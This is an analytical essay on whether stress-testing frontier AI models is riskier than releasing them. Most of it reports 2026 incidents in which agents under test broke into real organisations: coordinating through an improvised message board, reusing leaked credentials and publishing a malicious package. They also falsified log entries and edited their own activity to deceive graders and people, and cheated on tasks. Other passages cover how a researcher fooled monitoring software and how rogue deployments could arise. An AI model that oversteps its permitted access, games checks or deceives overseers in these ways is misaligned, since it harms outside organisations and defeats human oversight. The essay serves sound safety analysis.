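For example, suppose a disaster requires three difficult steps, each with a one-in-100 chance of success in any run. If every run starts from scratch, each has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three steps, and 1,000 runs have about a 0.1% chance of producing the disaster. If each run can start from the steps that earlier runs completed, 1,000 runs have a more than 99% chance. In that case, testers who measured the danger of a single isolated run would badly underestimate e.

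### Would the model have escaped anyway?

The arithmetic so far assumes that disasters during the test and disasters after release are unrelated. Defenders of testing object that a model able to evade its testers would also evade the public, so the test would only bring forward a disaster that release would have caused anyway.

If this is always true, the result of the worked example changes. The test with a 0.3% chance of disaster seemed to raise the total risk to 0.93%. But the 1% release risk already includes those cases, so the release adds only 0.7%. The total is 0.3% + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7%, or about 0.74%, which is less than the 0.90% without the test. The limit for e rises from 0.27% to 0.73%. If the company was also certain to release the model if it ran no test, the limit would equal d. Any test that was safer than release and had some chance of stopping it would then lower the total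 risk, which is the comparison argument's conclusion.

The objection can succeed even if it isn't true every time, because the 0.3% test lowers the total as long as release would also have caused at least 16% of the disasters the test might cause.

The scale of release is good evidence for the objection. Jones and colleagues note that a typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas released models handle billions a day. The table compares 3,000 test runs with a billion runs after release, assuming that every run is independent and equally dangerous, and that r is still 0.9 and s is still 0.3.

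| Chance of disaster per run | Chance during the test | Chance after release | Total risk without the test | Total risk with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0003% | 63% | 57% | 40% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% | Nearly 100% | 90% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% | 90% | 98% |

For the two less dangerous models, the test adds very little risk and prevents a lot of risk from release. The most dangerous model would probably cause the disaster during the test, before anyone could use the results. Release would almost certainly have caused it too, but there was a 10% chance that the company would not release the model, and the test removes most of that chance of avoiding the disaster. So the objection is weakest for the models people worry about most.

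It also depends on each run being about as dangerous after release as in the test, which is doubtful when testers switch off filters and tell the model to attack. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote that the reduced safeguards in other incidents, which happened in tests run by outside groups, "did not reflect ordinary deployment". But some users will try to get around the filters. OpenAI also expects many models from other developers, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If they do, some of the harm a test might cause would happen anyway.

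As in the GPT-4 dispute, much depends on whether the model would attempt the harm without being told to. If it would, release gives it many more opportunities to do so, and the test adds little risk.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal tests, and that release is no longer the important barrier. If he is right, testing such a model is not uniquely dangerous. But a low risk compared with release would not be very reassuring, since a disaster could happen before the company decided whether to release the model.

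### What makes a test riskier compared with release

The comparison argument becomes weaker as e rises or d falls. Several conditions can cause this:

- **The testers remove protections that the released model will keep.** This raises e without changing d.
- **The model can reach real systems.** A mistake can make this possible, or testers can choose it, as AISI did in a test of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic described. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real systems and, after the recent containment failures, should not try to. Less realistic tests lower e, but they may lower s as well.
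- **The testers bring out behaviour that users would not.** They might train the model to be harmful, or give it better tools and a stronger push to attack than it would get after release.
- **There are many runs, and they can share what they find.** More runs raise e even when they are isolated, and shared discoveries can raise it much faster.
- **Nobody stops the test in time.** A test's small scale is less of an advantage if harmful runs continue after a warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted the company on June 27 to suspicious activity by models under test, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
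- **The release would be narrow or well protected.** A model that only a few vetted partners will use, under close monitoring, has a lower d than one that anyone can use.
- **The model is much more capable than the ones the sandbox was built for.** Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders. As the chance of escape per run grows, e can keep rising after d has come close to 100%.

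## Tests in 2026 that reached real systems

In 2026, models attacked the systems of real organisations during tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI. None of the attacks caused irreversible or catastrophic harm. They provide the first real evidence on quantities for which the worked examples had to use invented numbers, such as how often a run goes wrong and how long testers take to notice.

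In every well-documented case, testers had told a model to break into a practice system and it went on to attack a real one. The table compares the three sets of tests that have the fullest published accounts. An agent is a copy of a model working on a task by itself, so each agent counts as one run.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | A research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Early Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | Claude Mythos 5 and, in one run, GPT-5.6 Sol |
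| Release | Never planned for the prototype; GPT-5.6 Sol already public | Not planned for the research model; the others were production models | Both were production models |
| Safeguards off | Filters, standing instructions and automatic review | Filters and monitoring | Filters |
| Internet access intended? | No | No | Yes |
| Runs that attacked or overstepped | About 700, out of tens of thousands | 7, of which 6 were among 141,006 reviewed in July | 10 out of 122 |
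| When the testers noticed | 8 days after the break-in began | Up to 7 months later | 3 days after the behaviour began |

### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal store, which could download from the internet.

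Most of the attackers were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few employees used it, for internal research. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to attack Hugging Face. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices and estimated that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the prototype and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

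Both models ran without the filters that block customers from dangerous cybersecurity work. They also lacked the standing instructions that tell released models to stay within bounds, and a separate model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI had software that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests.

The company had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the software store. The alert that Axios reported came the next day, when a security tool detected scanning of the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. The agents kept control of the store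 for another week, until their activity crashed it late on July 4.

After a second alert on July 5, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' passwords and blocked the flaw. Cybersecurity tests started again on July 7, but thousands of supposedly separate runs still shared a store. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

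Within about a day, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, and these agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

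The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they thought a grading program would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so submitting the flags would have been enough.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By July 13, they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also copied some private data and posted parts of it publicly.

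OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspected that some outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* on July 16, the company described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said it did not know which model was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

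OpenAI finally found the cause through a July 19 alert about a different attack, on its own research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a group of servers. Some of these agents were copies of another internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and they had used material left behind by earlier agents to get back in. Staff investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face passwords, and on July 20 OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were probably dealing with the same incident.

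OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models' reasoning, as of late August, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But by late August, OpenAI knew what to look for. The June 27 alert is another reason for caution, because the people who received it let the test continue.

The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read more than a thousand very long records. In about 7% of those records, the agents had falsified entries so that the log showed one command when they had run another. The falsified entries the investigators found were small trials meant to fool the grading program, but a human supervisor reading the log would have seen the same false entries.

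### A faulty environment that several developers shared

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own tests, starting on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. All three had happened in an environment built by Irregular, which designs and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

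In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model identified the system as real and continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers around the world use. The package was available for about an hour before the library's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

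The third incident involved a research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic did not intend it for general release. The model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of records its July scan had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is some evidence against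 larger undetected break-ins, although the first scan had also relied on AI and had missed one of the four incidents.

Nobody was watching these runs, which each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Once Anthropic looked, it found the first three incidents within a day, but the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after closer study. It found that the models had tended to explain away strong evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had reasoned early on that publishing the package would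 be wrong if the internet were real, and then convinced itself that it wasn't. The open connection made the attacks possible, but a better-behaved model would have stopped sooner.

Other developers had used Irregular's tests as well:

- **OpenAI.** On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had reached the internet from a test meant to be closed. In one test, a model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. This was separate from the Hugging Face incident.
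- **Meta.** On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identified the model, citing The Information, as one that Meta had released in July. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) added that it had reportedly altered the victim's internal systems. Two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive questioning its containment, its monitoring and the way it authorises tests with weaker safeguards.
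- **Google.** In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded on a blog that tracks such cases.

Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case had exactly the same cause as Anthropic's and involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack. So these cases are largely one mistake, repeated wherever developers used the same supplier, rather than independent evidence that tests often go wrong. But sharing a supplier also meant that one mistake could expose real organisations to several companies' models.

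### AISI's test with deliberate internet access

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs, and the agents had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. The developers' cybersecurity filters were off. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but they didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

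Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

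GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one run. It reused an access credential that an agent from the other developer had left in public view, and it opened a server in its test environment to the internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated network, but the set-up did not work.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, a much quicker response than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But the behaviour had already gone on for three days. The alert came from general security software, and AISI had no system designed for monitoring the test as it ran.

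Some of the tasks contained errors that made them look impossible to solve within the permitted area. Like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, these may have pushed agents towards forbidden methods. AISI did not think this fully explained the behaviour, because some agents went outside the permitted area even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### How serious the harm was

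The incidents did real but limited harm, none of it irreversible or catastrophic. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic said none of the models in its first three incidents had copied itself out of the test or deliberately tried to escape.

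Some smaller effects may be permanent. Once an agent has posted private data in public, nobody can be sure of removing every copy, and a company may not be able to restore every deleted record. But these are ordinary consequences of a computer break-in, and they are very different from a model spreading beyond anyone's control.

Much of what limited the harm was outside the testers' control. Hugging Face's security team locked the agents out, the software library removed the malicious package, and a maintainer rejected the malicious code. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

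The agents' aims also limited the harm. They were trying to pass a test, and the ones at Hugging Face stopped partly because they found nothing that would help them pass. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done more damage. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether these agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, so it is unclear how close the incident came to causing more serious harm.

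### One run in 23,500, or one in 12?

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs overstepped, or about one in 12. At Anthropic's rate, the chance of even one such run in 122 would be about 0.5%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but the two rates measure different things.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. AISI counted every action outside the limits of its test, including failures and minor steps such as opening accounts with outside services. AISI's count would be much lower by Anthropic's standard, and perhaps zero, because the most serious attempts in its test failed.

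The two totals also cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic included every run in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, across many exercises and several models. Anthropic did not say in its July report how many of those runs had an open connection, and a model without one cannot attack a real company. AISI's runs all had a connection and all used the same difficult challenge.

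Adding the fourth incident does not produce a better rate. Its run came from records outside the July scan, so seven out of 141,006 would be wrong. Seven out of 481 million would be about one in 69 million, but that total includes a huge number of records from work unrelated to breaking into systems.

In AISI's tests, the rate of overstepping varied widely between models. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. For a similar test of Mythos 5, with open internet access and no filters, the expected rate is probably closer to one in five than to either headline rate.

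Even that figure depends on treating the runs as separate, when they were connected. Most of AISI's 19 cases came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In OpenAI's case, the extreme example, an agent's chance of attacking Hugging Face depended heavily on whether it had been in contact with the others. If "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 100,000, between one in 29 and one in 143 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when it began, more than 90% joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their task.

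None of these rates is an estimate of e, the chance that a test causes an irreversible disaster, because no disaster happened. Even if AISI's 122 runs had been independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster per run was below about one in 41. The rates are more useful as a measure of containment. After these incidents, testers can no longer safely assume that agents using the strongest models will almost never touch a real system during a cybersecurity exercise.

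### Which premises of the comparison argument held

The defence of the GPT-4 tests assumed that people would soon use the model under looser control anyway. This was true of most of the production models, but not of OpenAI's prototype, which did most of the damage at Hugging Face, or of Anthropic's research model. The companies could not justify testing those two models by pointing to a more dangerous release. They would have to justify it by what the results changed for later models or, in the prototype's case, for its limited internal use.

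The public was already using GPT-5.6 Sol, so a test could no longer prevent its release, although the results could still lead OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. The model took part in both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident, yet AISI knew of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Its public record was therefore a poor guide to what it would do in a test, which weakens the argument from months of ordinary use that ARC's defenders had made for GPT-4.

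The defence also assumed that testers would not make a model more dangerous than other users would. In all three of the best-documented cases, testers had switched off filters that the released versions keep. Anthropic and OpenAI say their normal safeguards would have blocked or flagged the behaviour. The companies have an interest in saying so, but Wijk and colleagues also thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the actions at Hugging Face, though they did not study the question directly. A test without those filters needs stronger containment than ordinary use does.

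The clearest failure was in supervision. In 2023, a researcher carried out GPT-4's commands and could refuse any of them, but in 2026 agents worked for hours or days without anyone approving their actions. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The testers had not done some of the basic work that Christiano's comparison depended on.

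The last assumption was that people would act on what a test revealed. OpenAI did so after July 19, shutting down the prototype and stopping all work with it by July 25, but it had continued or restarted testing after each earlier warning. At Anthropic, evidence of a serious problem went unread in the records from January, and nobody found it until newer models had replaced Opus 4.6. When results go unread for that long, the test provides almost none of its benefit, though its risk is no lower.

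AISI defends its test by saying that it exists to uncover such behaviour before developers deploy more capable models widely. The incident did reveal deception that nobody had asked for, and AISI published it within about a week. But the agents tried to deceive real people, and AISI could have learned much of the same from agents whose connection let them do little more than download tools.

AISI admitted that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough, which supports the worry about precedent that ARC's critics raised in 2023. The judgement may well have been right for the models AISI had at the time, but it became wrong because the test stayed the same while the models became more capable.

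## Harm seen during training and after release

The comparison argument could still hold despite the incidents of 2026 if training and release had done more harm than the tests did. Companies and researchers have documented agents reaching external systems without permission during training, and hackers using released models to break into well over a hundred organisations.

### METR's argument about danger before release

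In January 2025, METR argued that AI companies relied too heavily on testing a model shortly before release. That approach suits products such as cars and medicines, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model could harm the public while it was still inside the company:

- Someone could steal the weights, or steal the company's methods and build a similar model.
- Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons.
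- The model could pursue aims that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's machines or recruit human supporters, and METR noted that such behaviour could begin during training.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent most of this, and even if a company stopped using the model, a thief could still steal the weights. METR compared AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anyone uses them. It wanted companies to keep testing but start earlier, forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle.

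Both sides of the dispute can use this argument. It supports the comparison argument, because a model is already dangerous before testers get it. But a critic can reply that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe, even during testing. METR treated tests as a remedy and did not discuss the harm they might do. Testing earlier could add to that harm, because developers would be testing models they had not finished training to behave well, but it would also give them more time to act on the results.

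### Agents that overstepped during training

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI traced some of the agents' behaviour to training. On May 8, 2026, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get out through the internal software store, the route other agents took in July.

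On May 12, an agent in a different run left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, another agent from that experiment, which was allowed to use the internet, looked for the file on Hugging Face using a site user's login token that was already visible online. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store, six weeks before agents did the same in the July tests. On May 26, agents in unrelated research work used exposed tokens to post a file and run a program on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence linking that episode to the July attack.

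These agents did little damage, but they used real people's accounts without permission, and training rewarded some of the behaviour that led to such acts. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded for a correct answer. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the July incident. In one of those runs, the agents also probed off-limits systems more and more often. Their unauthorised messages to one another did not become much more common, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

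OpenAI discovered much of this only when it looked back after July. Until then, it had monitored models' reasoning mainly in employees' everyday coding work, rather than in research such as training runs.

The Hugging Face break-in is hard to assign to a single stage because training encouraged the behaviour. It counts against testing when someone is deciding whether to run the test, since the model has already been trained by then. It also counts against the earlier decision to train such a model, because training can lead to harm in later tests.

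Another developer saw an agent overstep in training before OpenAI did. *Let It Flow* (2025) introduced ROME, a model built for long programming tasks. The firewall at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese computing provider, flagged suspicious traffic from the researchers' training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network, but the alerts kept coming back, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

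The records showed that the agent had opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside the cloud and had used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them. The researchers described this as a side effect of reinforcement learning. The matching records are good evidence that the agent took these actions, but they do not establish why.

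*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes similar trouble in the sandboxes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses for both training and tests. Agents searched system files for leaked answers and tried to forge requests from users. After engineers restricted access to those files, one agent tried to get around the restriction, damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents crashed machines accidentally, including one that ran its attack in a cybersecurity task inside its own sandbox instead of on the practice target. The paper does not separate training from testing in these examples, but the distinction may not matter much for this kind of behaviour, because the agents do similar tasks on the same machines in both.

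Anthropic's records are the closest thing to a direct comparison between testing and training. When the company looked for other break-ins, including in training runs, it found none as severe as the four in cybersecurity tests. One likely reason is that those tests tell a model to attack something, which most training tasks do not. Another is that Anthropic had been checking its training more carefully than its tests. In April 2026, it stopped all changes to its main training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including broken tasks and ones that a model could pass by cheating. It acknowledged that it had overlooked tests in its security work, especially those run by outside partners. For most tests, it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

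Agents have overstepped in similar ways during training and testing, but the worst known harm to outsiders happened in tests. For attacks that a model makes on outside systems without being told to, the record does not support ranking testing as less risky than training.

### Companies' own use of their agents

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents of February and March plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one. METR found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously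 tried to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and trying to defeat its monitoring software. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, and monitors can read that reasoning, so METR thought a model would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

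The July attack on Hugging Face fits this assessment fairly well. Hundreds of agents worked together for days without OpenAI realising what they were doing, but they could not stop the company from shutting them down once it investigated. Unlike in a rogue deployment, OpenAI had started all the agents itself, for a test.

METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when a task was hard. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This suggests the agents were mostly trying to finish their work, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

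METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who checked its work more closely. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had been using it.

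These numbers cannot show which stage or company is most dangerous. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24 and OpenAI for three, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more. Companies supplied the other two cases anonymously. METR warns that it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

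### Attacks with released models

Harm after release has been much larger, and people have directed most of it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

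Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided what data to take. Claude made the attackers' job harder by exaggerating its results and sometimes inventing them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

The attackers persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms and telling it that it was taking part in a defensive test. This is relevant to the argument that testers put models in situations that ordinary users do not, because a hacker can tell a released model that a real attack is only an exercise. The resulting attack has a target that somebody chose for its value.

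Later cases did more damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Its agents watched for security products that detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until those products no longer detected it.

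The same document describes thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic says these cases are the most notable it found and are not typical of misuse.

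Such attacks have become cheap. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, relays a Reuters account of a hacker who set agents to work on more than 1,200 websites from September 25, 2026. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, without further instructions. The hacker paid about $5,000 to use models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or roughly $50 per break-in. All the known test incidents of 2026 together reached roughly a tenth as many organisations as this one attack.

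Not all of this is added risk from release, because spies and criminals stole data before they had AI. Anthropic tries to estimate the added risk from how much faster, wider and deeper an attack went with AI's help, but it is hard to know what the same people would have done without it. Releasing a model also adds less risk if hackers can already download one nearly as good. A researcher at Georgetown University told Forlini that attackers can use open models of similar ability, which cost less but may take more work to set up.

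The totals for released models also obscure a difference between older and newer ones. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which it released with stronger safeguards. Yet Mythos 5 attacked real systems in tests by both Anthropic and AISI, where the filters were off. Up to August 2026, the known attacks on outsiders by Anthropic's most capable models came from tests. This is the pattern we would expect if a company protected its released models well but its tests badly. It is limited evidence that release was safer, because those models had been available for only part of the period and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

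### Why the totals are hard to compare

The largest public count of harm after release is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports. It lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and November 17, 2026 in which the attackers used AI or probably did, and 177 of these were from 2026. The AI carried out the attack mostly by itself in only 25 of the 289, and in 197 it assisted a person. The collection also includes scams with cloned voices and faked video calls, which have little to do with the dangers that testers of AI agents worry about.

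Released models also have far more chances to do harm. Suppose that a company's tests consist of 100,000 runs and lead to five break-ins. After release, people use the model 10 billion times and 1,000 of those uses end in a break-in. A test run is then 500 times as likely to cause a break-in as a single use after release, but release causes 200 times as many break-ins. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published enough data to replace them with real ones.)

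The comparison argument depends on total harm, because a company decides whether to run a set of tests and whether to release a model. The rate of harm per run matters when deciding how strongly to contain each run. Defenders of testing can therefore be right that release does more harm overall, even if the tests are badly run.

Different people also notice harm at each stage. After release, victims and security firms can discover an attack, and developers look for misuse by their customers. Anthropic, for example, based one analysis on 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. During training, often only the developer has the records, and it may not read them or publish what it finds. The ROME team learned of its agent's behaviour from a firewall alarm. Tests received unusually close attention after July 2026, when several developers went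 back through old records, so part of the rise in known test incidents may come from people looking harder.

### Which kinds of harm the record can rank

For deliberate attacks using AI, the record clearly supports ranking testing as less risky than release. Testers are not trying to steal data or extort money, and the known thefts after release are much larger than anything that happened in a test. Testing can also do the most good against these attacks, if it leads a developer to build safeguards that stop some of the attackers.

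The best-documented attacks by models on outsiders whom nobody had chosen as targets, however, happened in tests. One plausible reason, besides closer scrutiny of tests, is that released products include instructions and software that restrain the model. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that these could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems during the same exercise. A reduction that large would make a test run without them much more dangerous than an ordinary use of the same model. Release could still lead to more such attacks in total because released models are used so much more, but the published cases do not show that it has.

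Counts of known thefts are of little use for judging the risk that a model's weights will be stolen, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet and the company may never find out. The case for ranking testing below training on this risk rests instead on how theft works, since training creates the weights and a test need not make them any easier to steal.

For irreversible disasters, every stage has a count of zero, and zeros cannot rank the stages. After n independent runs without a disaster, testers can be 95% confident that the chance per run is below the value of p for which

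(1 − p)^n = 0.05

But (1 − p)^n is also the chance that the next n runs will all end safely. If p were at that limit, the chance of at least one disaster in the next n runs would be 95%. This holds whether n is 122 test runs or a billion conversations with the public. A billion safe conversations would show that each one carries very little risk, but would not by themselves show that the next billion will be safe.

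Those conversations would be more reassuring about a small test of the same model. If test runs were no more dangerous than conversations, the chance of a disaster in 1,000 test runs would be below about 0.0003%. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because GPT-5.6 Sol's public record was a poor guide to its behaviour in tests.

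## Experiments on what made the tests hazardous

Several features of the 2026 tests could explain why models attacked real systems, including open internet connections, vague instructions, impossible tasks and missing safeguards. The models' own recklessness could also have contributed. Most of the incidents combined several of these factors, so it is impossible to tell from the records alone how much each one mattered. In September 2026, Anthropic published experiments that changed some of the factors one at a time.

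### Restarting a recorded run

The main method was resampling, in which researchers cut off the record of a run at a point of interest, such as just before an attack, and let the model continue from there many times. They may first edit the record, for example by adding evidence that a website is real. Another model then counts how often the model under study still takes the harmful action. In longer reruns, a Claude model simulates the replies of outside systems, so the model under study cannot harm anything real.

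The repetition is necessary because a model can act differently each time it starts from the same point. Macar (2025) argues in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to determine what caused a decision. Researchers can estimate an edit's effect by comparing reruns with and without it.

One weakness of the method is that the model's earlier misbehaviour is already in the record, so the model may just continue the pattern. Macar also found that inserting text the model had not written had small and unstable effects. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for comparing the live run with an unedited restored copy, in case restarting alone changes the behaviour. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between its conditions than in any single rate.

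### How each model responded to new evidence

Claude Mythos 5 had convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation. To test whether the model could recognise evidence that the internet was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way.

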